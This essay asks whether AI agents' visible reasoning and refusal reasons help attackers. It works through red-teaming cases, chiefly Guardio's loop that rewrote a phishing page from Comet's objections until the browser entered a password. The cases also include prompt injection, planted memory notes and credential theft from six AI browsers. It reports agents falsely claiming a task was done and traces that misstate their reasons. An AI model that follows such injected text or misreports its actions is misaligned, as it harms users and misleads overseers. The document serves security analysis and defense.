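# Does an AI agent's visible reasoning help attackers?

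## What AI agents show of their reasoning, and who can read it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, so it can carry out a task over many steps. Most agents now run on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Products differ in how much of this reasoning they show. Readers may learn from it why an agent made a mistake or stopped, and an attacker may learn why an attack failed and what to change before the next try. How serious this is depends on what the text contains and who can see it.

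### Reasoning models and agents

A language model writes text in tokens, pieces about a word long or shorter. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, teaches a reasoning model to use some of those tokens to work on a problem before it answers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI described how its model o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

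The resulting text, called the *reasoning trace*, is everything the model writes while working towards an answer or action, before the answer itself. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that, despite the industry's mystique, traces "really are just text". A trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for how far a trace states the considerations that produced the answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested this by slipping reasoning models a hint and checking whether their traces mentioned it, which they often did not. So an attacker who reads a trace sees the model's written reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the answer.

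An AI agent writes some reasoning, makes a tool call (such as opening a page or clicking a button), and then reasons about the result before making the next call. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of a model that operates a computer for its user through virtual mouse clicks and key presses. Such an agent writes new reasoning each time it reads a page, file or message, including any that a stranger wrote to mislead it.

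### Five kinds of text from one login

Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to an online shop and reorder coffee filters. The agent follows a link in an email to a page with the shop's logo and a password box, but at a web address the shop has never used. It stops without entering the password.

In the raw trace, the agent might spend several paragraphs noting the logo, comparing the address with the one on earlier receipts, considering whether the shop has moved to a new site, and deciding to stop. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter, rewritten version of the trace that the product shows instead of the original. Here it might read, "The agent checked whether the page was genuine. The address did not match."

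*Narration* is the running account an agent gives of what it sees, checks and plans while it acts, such as "I've opened the login page and am checking the address before I enter the password." It can look just like a summary on the screen, but the model writes narration for the person watching, while a summary condenses the reasoning the model wrote while working out its next step.

A *refusal message* is the text that appears when the agent declines a request or when its *guardrail*, a separate check that approves or blocks actions and replies, intervenes. In the shop case, the message might include the reason (the address is wrong) or only a statement that the agent cannot complete the task. A refusal that gives no reason, or the same fixed sentence every time, is a *silent refusal*.

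The last item, an *encrypted reasoning block*, is the trace turned into a long string of characters that nobody is supposed to read. The company's server sends the block to the customer's software, which sends it back with its next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) list three functions of this arrangement in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. It keeps the trace confidential, it lets the company detect tampering before the trace goes back into the model, and it means the company doesn't have to store every customer's reasoning, because the customer's machine holds the block between requests. Without the block, the shopping agent would reach its next step with no record of the reasoning that made it distrust the page.

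### Attacks, and how to count them

A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a model gives help it has learned to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it obeys them. A user who persuades the shopping agent to open a stranger's account has jailbroken it. Text on the shop's page that gets the agent to send the password elsewhere is a prompt injection. A fake login page can fool the agent the way it would fool a person, without containing any instructions.

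Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted harmful goals that the attacker achieves. When Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported preventing 88% of prompt injections against the model's computer use, up from 74% without its new defenses. Those figures correspond to attack success rates of 12% and 26%.

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries. If one attempt works 12% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. An *adaptive attacker* uses the response to each attempt to change the next one. Visible reasoning would help this attacker if it made each failure more informative. An experiment can detect that only if attackers who can read the reasoning get the same number of tries as attackers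 who cannot.

### Who can read what

The most obvious reader is the user, who sees the final answer, any refusal message and whatever else the product displays. With a closed commercial model, those other displays are typically narration and at most a summary of the reasoning. In a jailbreak the user is also the attacker, so anything the product shows to help honest users reaches the attacker too.

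An attacker who wants to fool other people's agents can get the same view by running their own copy of the product. They sign up as an ordinary customer, point the agent at their own imitation of the shop, and watch what it does, without anyone else seeing the failed attempts. The researchers who attacked Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, could work from such a copy. If the product runs on an *open-weight* model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, the attacker can run the model on its own and read the entire trace. What the attacker learns helps only to the extent that the victim's agent behaves like the attacker's copy, but customers of the same product normally have the same model and guardrail.

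The author of a page or tool that the agent uses sees much less. The imitation shop's server receives page requests, clicks and anything typed into its forms, and a tool's author receives the inputs of each call. Neither author sees the trace, the summary or the narration, so they learn the agent's reasons only if it includes them in something it sends, such as a message to the shop's support desk. Otherwise, the shop's author can tell that the agent left without entering a password but has to guess why.

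Standard web encryption usually prevents anyone between the agent and the company's server from reading the traffic. The traffic is readable to people who control the device or the network gateway, such as an employer that inspects its staff's traffic or an attacker who examines the traffic of their own copy of the agent. They can see whatever the server sends to the application, which may be more than the application displays, but they cannot read an encrypted reasoning block.

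Finally, programming agents save each session to disk, and developers often publish these logs along with their code. A reader of a published log sees the commands, the results and the visible messages, but usually not the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for the reasoning in the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a 600-character signature but no text. The signature is the encrypted block, which should be useless to a stranger, but Panfilov and colleagues recovered readable text from blocks in public logs.

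### Three things that can leak

*Reasoning leakage* occurs when a trace, summary, narration or refusal message reveals useful information to someone who should not have it. The term covers three different losses, which affect different people.

This section is mainly about attackers learning the reasons behind an agent's safety decisions. If the shopping agent reports that it stopped because of the address, whoever made the fake page learns that the logo and layout passed but the address did not. This puts other users of the same agent at risk, because they will meet the next version of the page.

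When an agent logs in for a user, its trace may repeat the user's email address, home address or password. A leak of that data harms the user directly, whether or not anyone is trying to get past a guardrail. Anthropic warns in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, that thinking blocks (its name for stored reasoning) can contain private information that a person inspecting a transcript would not see. Traces can also contain dangerous technical content, even when the visible answer is a refusal.

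The third loss falls on the company. A trace shows how a capable model works through a problem, and a competitor can use many traces for *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. A distiller wants traces in bulk and cares far more about mathematics and programming than about why an agent distrusted a shop. An attacker may need only one sentence giving the reasons for a refusal, so a measure that stops distillation may do little to keep that sentence from them.

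### How the companies came to hide the trace

OpenAI released o1 in preview on September 12, 2024, with its raw reasoning hidden from users. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the option to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behavior, such as manipulation of the user. Monitoring requires the model to express its reasoning in unaltered form, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. Because untrained reasoning may contain things the company would not want customers to see, OpenAI showed them a summary written by a model. OpenAI did not list jailbreaks or prompt injections among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning.

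Developers were unhappy that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected to the policy and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. One complaint in the newsletter essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* was that developers paid for every token of the reasoning but did not get even the summary.

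In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and also displayed its full reasoning traces in its own chat application. Within weeks OpenAI made its reasoning summaries more detailed for a newer model, o3-mini, but kept the raw text hidden, as Mezha.Media reported in *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called the new display "a big step closer" to the raw text.

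Anthropic went further on February 24, 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thought process visible "in raw form". The company hoped that users would find answers easier to check and that outside researchers would study the traces. It also warned that malicious actors might use the visible thinking to build better jailbreaks. More speculatively, it worried that a model might start to hide some of its reasoning if it learned in training that the reasoning would be displayed.

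The evidence behind the jailbreak worry was thin at the time. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the release, introduced the worry with the word "anecdotally". It added that the extra information per query might reduce the computing an attacker needs to find a way around the safeguards. Anthropic judged the risk acceptable for that model, called the visible thinking a research preview and expected the concerns to grow with more capable versions. From the start, in rare cases where the thinking contained potentially harmful material on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks, users would see a fixed notice: "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response".

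Anthropic showed developers the raw reasoning text only briefly. With the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, developers received a summary instead. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, gave the purpose as "preventing misuse" but did not specify which misuse.

In August 2025, OpenAI published open-weight models called gpt-oss. It could not hide these models' traces itself, so it advised the businesses that would run them to do so. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says that a trace might contain harmful content or reveal information the business did not intend to share, such as the rules in its instructions to the model. The second reason is relevant to attackers, though OpenAI did not mention them. For example, a shop might tell its customer-service agent never to change a delivery address without a certain piece of proof. If the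 agent repeats that rule in a visible trace, any customer, including a dishonest one, can learn what proof is needed.

By 2026 the companies had begun restricting how the encrypted blocks could be used, and distillation had become their main stated reason. Anthropic checks that a customer returns each block with the conversation that produced it. This check applies to all accounts on its newest models, and on other models to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for its API, the interface through which a developer's program calls the model. Several recent models also cannot read a block from an unrelated account, partly to protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a customer switches organization or moves to a less capable model, which its guide to reasoning models describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

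The companies' choices to show or hide reasoning are therefore weak evidence on whether visible reasoning helps attackers. A company that feared only imitation by competitors would also hide its traces. Anthropic's February 2025 explanation is the only one above that explicitly mentions the risk of jailbreaks, and Anthropic gave it while choosing to show the trace.

### What products show now

The large closed models no longer return raw reasoning traces to ordinary developers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

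| Product | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, up to Fable 5.2 | Never | Available; off by default on newer models | Yes |
| OpenAI API, up to GPT-6.2 | Never | Available on request | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Gemini API, 2.5 and 3 series | No | Available on request | Yes |
| gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight reasoning models | Yes, to whoever runs the model | At the operator's choice | Not needed |

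McCanna reported that a customer could get Claude's full thinking under an enterprise agreement, but Anthropic's current documentation describes no setting that returns it. On several recent Claude models, a request that tries to get the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused, and the API labels that refusal "reasoning_extraction". Google presents summaries of the reasoning as a way to understand failures and improve prompts, but doesn't say why it withholds the rest.

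According to OpenAI's advice on gpt-oss, ChatGPT shows a summary of the reasoning written by a second model, which also blocks harmful content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the application may show a short preamble before the reasoning starts, and users can add instructions while the model is working. Raw traces are still available from open-weight models. Ronacher finds those traces long and confusing, and thinks that is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

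Even when an agent's reasoning trace is hidden, its reasons can still appear in summaries and in messages to the user. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, and a good summary would keep an idea like "the address does not match". Recent Claude models can also write a "progress update" before a tool call, a short note telling the user what the model has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic recommends a setting, still in testing, that shows these notes while the reasoning stays hidden. OpenAI's guide has a similar label, "commentary", for messages that an agent sends between steps. A shopping agent built this way could keep its whole trace hidden and still tell its user that it was leaving the page because of the address.

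## The argument that stated reasons help an attacker

The bluntest argument against letting an agent state its reasons comes from Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, a security company's report on AI browsers. It holds that a browser that explains why it stopped "teaches attackers how to bypass it", and should therefore stop without explaining. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The attacker can read the agent's words, or reproduce them by running a copy of the agent.
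2. The words reflect what decides whether the agent proceeds.
3. The attacker can change the thing that the words name.
4. The agent that decides for the victims behaves like the one the attacker tested.
5. The attacker could not learn the same thing as cheaply from the bare decision to proceed or stop.

### A toy example

Suppose an attacker builds a fake page with ten features, such as its logo, its greeting and the layout of its login box, each with two possible versions. The agent proceeds only if it trusts the version used for all ten. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and only one works. The attacker's first attempt gets four features wrong, but the attacker doesn't know which ones or how many.

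If the agent answers only yes or no, each refusal rules out only one combination. The attacker tries the remaining 1,023 in random order. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 1,023)/2 = 512 more tries. If the agent names one fault each time it refuses, the attacker can fix that feature before trying again, so four more tries are enough.

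At a minute a try, 512 tries take about eight and a half hours, which is feasible for a patient attacker with a script. With twenty features, the average rises to 524,288 tries, or about a year, while an attacker who reads the reasons needs at most twenty tries. Each extra feature doubles the work for an attacker who can't see the reasons, because they have to get every feature right at once, but adds at most one try for an attacker who can.

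A real agent is less rigid than this. If it would overlook any single fault, eleven combinations work, and an attacker needs about 85 tries without stated reasons and three with them. Reasons give no advantage to an attacker who already knows the safer version of every feature, since that attacker can set all ten correctly and succeed on the next try. Attackers can copy much of what they need from a real shop's page.

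The agent's behavior may also show how many faults remain, for example if it gets one step further into the login for each feature it accepts. The attacker can then change one feature at a time, keeping the changes that help and undoing the others. That takes at most ten tries and about nine on average, which is not much worse than the four needed when the agent names each fault. And if the attacker cannot fake one of the four features at fault, such as the shop's real web address, no number of tries will work. Naming that fault at most saves the attacker some effort.

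### Whether the words are available and accurate

An attacker who signs up as a customer sees only the words the company chooses to display, and the company could replace every reason with one fixed sentence. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which studies guardrails whose messages an attacker can read, points out that a silent guardrail reveals only its decision, which the attacker would see anyway from whether the action took effect. So the company largely controls whether the first premise holds, except with open-weight models. But a silent guardrail achieves little if the agent then describes the problem in its narration.

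An attacker may be able to see the agent's stated reasons, but those reasons may be wrong about what decided the outcome, as research on faithfulness suggests they sometimes are. Wrong reasons can leave the attacker worse off than no reasons. Suppose the toy agent names one of the ten features at random each time, and the attacker switches it. The attacker then needs about 1,170 tries on average to reach the right combination, more than twice as many as with systematic guessing.

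A real attacker would notice that the advice wasn't working and stop following it. Stated reasons can also help an attacker without accurately describing the model's inner workings, as long as changing the things they cite tends to change what the agent does. A guardrail that applies a written rule and reports which rule it applied easily meets that standard, so its messages may be more useful to an attacker than a model's long account of its reasoning.

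### Reasons an attacker can act on

Suppose an agent refuses to log in to a bank because the page has no trust badge, the small seal some sites display to show that they are secure. An attacker who reads this reason can paste in a badge. The badge is a *forgeable condition*, a requirement that an attacker can meet just by adding or changing text they control, including the code of their own page. The bank's ownership of the page's domain is not forgeable, because the attacker would have to take over a domain that belongs to the bank, so an agent can mention it at little risk.

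This holds only if the agent checks ownership. If it stops because an address "looks unfamiliar", the attacker can register one that looks more familiar.

Man and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rent payment. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which is going up by 100 euros. An attacker has added a new bank account to the notice, and the guardrail blocks the payment. They compare three messages it might send:

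- A fixed refusal stops the theft, but the agent gives up on the rent increase too.
- An explanation that the recipient must appear in at least two transaction records sends the agent looking for a second record. The attacker supplies a forged one, and the money goes to the wrong account.
- A message that the user's request covers a change to the amount, but not to the recipient, lets the agent pay the new rent to the old account. The attacker gains nothing, because only the user can authorize a new recipient.

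The third message still gives a reason. Man and colleagues instruct their guardrail not to suggest any step that an attacker could satisfy "by mere assertion".

An experiment on agents' memories shows how much a defense's success can depend on what it checks. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), the attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory saying that it has already completed a safety step. A filter called SENTINEL looks for suspicious wording. Notes reworded to avoid what it flags fooled GPT-4o in at least 295 of 300 trials, with or without the filter. They never succeeded in 300 trials against a defense that checked whether the step had happened.

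The researchers also used a language model as the attacker. They gave it SENTINEL's list of warning signs and told it after each failure whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had not believed it. The model kept trying until it had ten notes that passed the filter and convinced the agent. The argument is about this kind of feedback, but the experiment had no comparison group of attackers without it.

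Legal scholars have had a similar dispute over algorithms that make decisions about people. The owners of these algorithms often say that disclosure would let people game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call such blanket claims overblown. They ask how closely the features an algorithm uses are tied to what it is meant to detect, how easily people can change those features, and whether doing so leads to mistaken decisions.

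The trust badge does badly on all three counts because it is weak evidence of honesty, anyone can add it, and adding it lets a thief pass the check. By contrast, a fake shop that removes its password box to satisfy the agent may pass the check, but it can no longer steal the password. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is possible only in a narrow range of situations. The range is probably wider for web pages, since a fraudster can rebuild a throwaway page, which a loan applicant cannot do with a credit history.

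### Whether one success carries over to the victims

A scam that works on an attacker's copy of an agent may not work on every victim's. Guardio goes too far when it argues that an attacker now has to fool only one model instead of millions of people, and that once a scam works, "it works on everyone who relies on that same agent". A victim's agent may have information the attacker's copy lacks. The shopping agent that treated the coffee shop's address as suspicious had earlier receipts to compare it with, and a copy on a new account would have none. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, and the company may change the model or the guardrail between the rehearsal and the attack.

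But the attacker's agent doesn't have to behave exactly like the victim's. A page that fools one in ten victims' agents is still worth sending to many people. The two agents don't even have to run the same model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how attackers can build a local substitute for a model from its predictions alone, and how inputs designed to fool one model can also fool another.

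### What a bare refusal already gives away

The last premise is the hardest to establish, because a plain yes or no can reveal a surprising amount. The classic example is from cryptography. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes an attack on a common way of encrypting messages in blocks, often of eight bytes. The sender fills the last block with padding in a fixed pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern and typically returns an error if the padding is wrong.

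An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can read it without learning the key by sending altered versions to the receiver and seeing which ones produce the error. Each reply shows only whether the padding was valid, but the attacker can make that depend on a single unknown byte, which has 256 possible values and takes 128 tries on average to find. Repeating this for every byte in an eight-byte block takes about 8 × 128 = 1,024 tries, although there are 256^8, or about 18 billion billion, possible blocks.

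As in the toy example, the attacker saves effort by solving a large problem one small piece at a time. Yet the receiver never stated a reason beyond "wrong padding", and Vaudenay noted that even a receiver that silently drops bad messages may reveal as much by its inactivity. The precedent therefore supports the worry that feedback helps attackers, but weakens the case that silence would stop them. The risk depends on whether the attacker can use the decision to test one thing at a time. The toy agent prevents this by demanding all ten features at once, but a real agent may not.

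Later attempts to close such leaks had mixed results. According to Wikipedia's *Padding oracle attack*, a 2014 attack called POODLE exploited the same kind of weakness in an old web encryption protocol, and in 2016 a repair to the encryption software OpenSSL was found to have opened a new leak. Vaudenay recommended checking that a message is authentic before looking at its padding, rather than making the error vaguer. An attacker who cannot forge proof of authenticity then gets the same rejection for every altered message.

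Research on model explanations comes closer to stated reasons. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) asked whether explanations could help an attacker tell if a particular record, such as one patient's hospital stay, was in a model's training data. Most of the explanations they tested were lists of numbers showing how strongly each feature of a record influenced the model's answer. Training tends to push the boundary between one answer and another away from the training records. Small changes to those records then have little effect on the model's output, and the numbers in the explanation vary less than they do for a record outside the training data. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variation falls below a threshold.

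The attack worked on two of six datasets, one of shopping histories and one of Texas hospital stays. It failed on two sets of images and on two datasets with few features per record. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation helped an attacker who also knew the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer was. One explanation method resisted the attack, but they suspected this was because it described the model less accurately.

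Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs when the attacker has no better method. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) compared attackers who tried to copy a model from its answers alone with attackers who also received numerical explanations. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries without explanations and 10 with them. For a classifier trained on a harder set of photographs, the figures were 10,000 and 100.

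Both studies used explanations calculated directly from the model, unlike the reasons an agent states in prose. An attacker who wants to improve a fake page can also get criticism elsewhere, such as from published advice on spotting scams or any open-weight model that will list what looks wrong. An agent's stated reasons help the attacker only to the extent that they are more useful than these other sources.

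### Should an agent be safe even when attackers know its reasons?

Many security engineers would object to this argument on principle. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One required that the system cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, states the modern form, that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. On this view, an agent is badly designed if it is safe only while attackers don't know why it stops, and hiding its reasons only delays the problem.

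In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defense to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An agent's sense of what looks suspicious meets neither condition, because the company can't easily replace it and anyone can learn about it by showing the agent one page after another. However, the paper's advice is about how to test defenses. A company can test its agent against attackers who know everything and still not publish the agent's reasons.

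The principle works well for rules that a designer can write down in full. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a system of explicit permissions for AI agents against an attacker who knows the whole design. The system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants aimed at forbidden outcomes. The remaining variant split the attack across separate sessions, which the designers acknowledge the system does not track. The designers also devised the attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks they didn't think of.

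When an agent has learned to judge whether a page looks like a scam, its developer cannot list every feature that matters or prove that no fake page will pass, and some fake page probably will. Secrecy then affects how long an attacker has to search for one. Pavlovic (2011) defends this use of secrecy in *Gaming security by obscurity*. He argues that modern cryptography assumes attackers have limited computing power, yet still treats them as programmers who will find any attack that exists. Real attackers have to probe, and a defender can learn from their probes. The company behind a hosted agent is well placed to do so because the probes pass through its servers. However, Pavlovic's argument is a theoretical sketch, and he does not measure how much secrecy delays attackers.

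Withholding reasons may not protect an agent much. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and far less well when attackers can probe repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. The same applies to an agent that anyone can subscribe to. Limiting repeated attempts might therefore protect the agent as much as withholding reasons, because it also slows an attacker who sees only a yes or no.

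Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied rules such as credit scoring, where people adjust their behavior to what they believe the rule rewards. They found conditions under which a hidden rule makes more errors than a public one designed with those adjustments in mind, and they call the difference the "price of opacity". Cofone and Strandburg (2026) add that decision-makers can use opacity to hide bias or inefficiency, and propose requiring disclosure in some cases despite the risk of gaming. An honest shop that an agent keeps rejecting wants to know the reason as much as a scammer does, but only the honest shop has a real address whose listing it can correct.

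## A demonstration on a shipped product: Perplexity's Comet browser

In March 2026 Guardio tested the argument on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Its researchers showed Comet a fake login page, passed the browser's objections to a program that rewrote the page, and repeated this until Comet entered the password. That took four versions of the page and less than four minutes. Guardio named the problem "agentic blabbering", meaning that the browser reveals what it sees, what it plans to do next and what it finds suspicious or safe. The Hacker News (2026) covered the study on March 11.

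### What the researchers could read

Comet's model runs on Perplexity's servers, and a browser extension carries out its commands on the user's computer. Guardio's researchers controlled the computer, so they could route the encrypted traffic between the two through an inspection tool, read it and store it in a database. This gave them a timeline of what the agent saw and clicked, along with its reasoning about what was happening. They found it "much richer" than the text in the chat window.

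Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an independent study of Comet's design, confirms that the model's reasoning reaches the user's machine. One connection streams the reasoning and replies to the panel where the user chats with the agent. Another carries commands such as clicks and page reads to the browser, and returns screenshots and results to the server.

The attack may not have needed the hidden part of the traffic. Guardio doesn't say whether the extra text was the model's raw trace, a summary or narration. The objections it reports from the four rounds sound like warnings to the user, and the *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists the browser's reasoning as visible. An attacker might have done just as well by copying the warnings off the screen.

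Guardio also found a privacy problem in the traffic. Comet constantly takes screenshots, which can include the user's inbox or invoices, and these were kept in cloud storage where anyone with the full link could open them without logging in.

All the traffic came from the researchers' own copy of Comet. That is enough for an attacker if the finished page also works on victims' copies, but Guardio doesn't report testing it on a second account or retesting it on the first.

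### Four rounds with a fake pet shop

In Guardio's scenario, someone receives an invoice from an online pet shop for something they don't remember buying. They ask Comet to log in to their account and submit the refund form. The shop is fake, and its login page is designed to steal the password. Comet received the same request in every round.

The researchers began with a deliberately terrible page to provoke an emphatic rejection that would show what Comet looks for. Comet took a screenshot and warned, with alert emojis, that the page looked like phishing. After each refusal, an AI program turned the objections into a list of changes and rebuilt the page without human help.

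In the second round Comet still flagged the page as suspicious, but its warning was calmer and more specific. Its objection was now, in effect, that there might be no real business behind the page, and it no longer objected to the page's crude look. In the third round Comet read the page's underlying structure as well as the screenshot for the first time. It listed several concerns, most of them now about whether the page was meant to manipulate its visitor.

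In the fourth round, Comet ran its checks and raised no meaningful concerns. It entered the password and reported that it had logged in and submitted the refund form. The page had no refund form, but a real user who read that report would have expected their money back.

Guardio compares this loop to a generative adversarial network, in which one model generates images, for example, and learns from a second model's attempts to tell them from real ones. The comparison is loose, because Guardio's generator was what it calls "a simple AI Agent", which edited a web page after reading criticism of the last version. The attack is more worrying in one respect, because it requires no expertise in training models.

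### What one run can establish

Guardio reports one run, with one product and one scenario. It did not run a second loop in which the rewriting program learned only that Comet had refused, so the result does not show that the explanations helped. Researchers have tested refusals without explanations on other systems. The first page was bad on purpose, and a program told only to make it look like a real shop might have fixed many of the same faults.

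Attackers can sometimes improve without reading any reasons. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents against a program that revised its method using only scores, such as how often the agent caught phishing emails or complied with them. The program became much more effective against four of the agents. A combined measure of failure rose from 0.12 to 0.95 out of 1 for the agent running Qwen3.7-Plus, while the agents running Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held fairly steady. An attacker learns more from a score averaged over a batch of emails than from a single refusal, so the program had better feedback than a silent Comet would give. Even so, Guardio can't assume that an attacker without explanations would have made no progress.

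Luck may also have played a part. In *Scamlexity*, a set of tests from August 2025, Guardio repeatedly asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake shop. Sometimes it refused, sometimes it asked the user to complete the checkout, and sometimes it paid. Comet might therefore have accepted the third pet-shop page on another try, or rejected the fourth.

An agent's objections can also weaken with repetition. *Harness Matters* (2026) describes an agent, Skyvern, filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. Skyvern at first refused to enter the number because it was risky. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through and kept refilling it. Over these repeats it dismissed the card field as irrelevant, then decided that the field was necessary, and finally entered the number, although no attacker was adapting anything. Guardio doesn't say whether Comet started each round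 in a fresh session, so repetition may have weakened Comet's objections too. I doubt it explains the whole result, because Comet's objections changed along with the page.

Guardio has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension that catches scams, as Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* noted. It had also predicted in *Scamlexity* that criminals would train scams against AI browsers. It says it built the Comet demonstration "to validate a thesis". This makes an independent repeat more valuable, though it doesn't suggest that Guardio misreported the run.

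The run does show that the attack is possible. Comet's objections were specific enough for a program to act on, the attacker could change the things it objected to, and the browser then handed over a password on a site it had flagged as phishing minutes earlier. Of the argument's five premises, this supports the ones about reading the agent's words and being able to act on them. Guardio's broader conclusions, that a finished scam works on everyone with the same agent and that the explanations are what let the attacker improve the scam, remain untested. Some retellings go further. The podcast page for IBM's *Perplexity Comet, agentic blabbering, and the shift-left failure* credits the researchers with "foolproof phishing websites", but they reported one website that fooled Comet once.

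### Scams that worked without the loop

Comet had already failed simpler tests. When it did buy the watch in *Scamlexity*, it filled in the user's saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. In another test, Comet followed a link in a fake bank email, treated the phishing page as a genuine login page and helped the user fill it in. In a third, it followed instructions hidden in a web page and downloaded a file, which Guardio had made harmless.

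The bank test is the clearest evidence that a scam can work without feedback from the agent. It used a real phishing page that had been online for several days. The page was presumably meant to trick people, and its makers had no obvious reason to study Comet.

That June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that LayerX, another security company, had found a weakness in six products. Five were the AI browsers Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, and the sixth was Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A malicious web page misled each agent about whether its actions had real consequences. All six then copied login credentials from the user's work account without hesitation and gave them to the attacker. The credentials were in a harmless test file.

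None of the six agents recognized the theft as a breach of its rules, so their reasoning contained no objection for an attacker to work around. LayerX does not say how many drafts its page went through, and its researchers could see the agents' reasoning, so they may have learned from it while developing the page. But telling the finished agents not to reveal their reasoning would not have protected the credentials.

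In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fall for scams that do not adapt to them. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had agents running six models attempt an ordinary task once on each site. The agents went through with the harmful step, such as paying or submitting a password, on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. Yet when asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognized 88% to 100% of the scam sites.

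Some of these agents noticed a suspicious condition and went ahead anyway, sometimes because they took the user's request as permission to accept it. An attacker wouldn't need to keep rewriting a page until such an agent stopped objecting, because its objections didn't determine what it did.

At roughly these rates, an attacker who tried four of the sites at random, learning nothing between tries, would fool the most resistant model at least once about 37% of the time and the least resistant about 82% of the time. The chance is probably lower for a login page, because the agents gave up credentials less readily than they made payments. Wu and colleagues didn't test Comet, and Guardio's four pages were versions of one site rather than four unrelated ones. Still, one success in four tries is not strong evidence that the attacker learned much from the three refusals.

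### Perplexity's response

Guardio doesn't mention telling Perplexity about the attack or receiving a reply, and the Hacker News article includes no comment from Perplexity. The only Comet fix it mentions is for separate flaws that Zenity Labs found. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack or announced a fix, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

Perplexity has taken some other security findings seriously. It hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the testers found four ways to extract private information from a user's Gmail, and Perplexity published a blog post and a research paper on how it had addressed them. The audit shows that Comet had some outside testing, although *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the paper behind the catalogue,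 had found none documented.

Perplexity has been less receptive to other security reports. It called a report by the security firm SquareX about a hidden interface in Comet "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. LayerX sent Perplexity its findings in October 2025 and lists the outcome as "Closed / ignored". LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the weakness in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, and the makers of the other three browsers never responded.

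Meanwhile, in late 2025, Perplexity introduced a side panel that let users follow more of Comet's reasoning as it worked. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* described the panel as a way to build users' confidence. In its summary of Perplexity's defenses, the security company Evoke Security (2025) listed notifications that tell users when Comet detects something suspicious.

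Perplexity also promised in its 2025 update that Comet would ask permission before risky steps such as logging in to an account. Guardio does not mention any such request in its pet-shop run, and testers for the AI Agent Index never saw one, though they may have used an earlier version. A request might not have helped much anyway, because the user had just asked Comet to log in and would probably have said yes.

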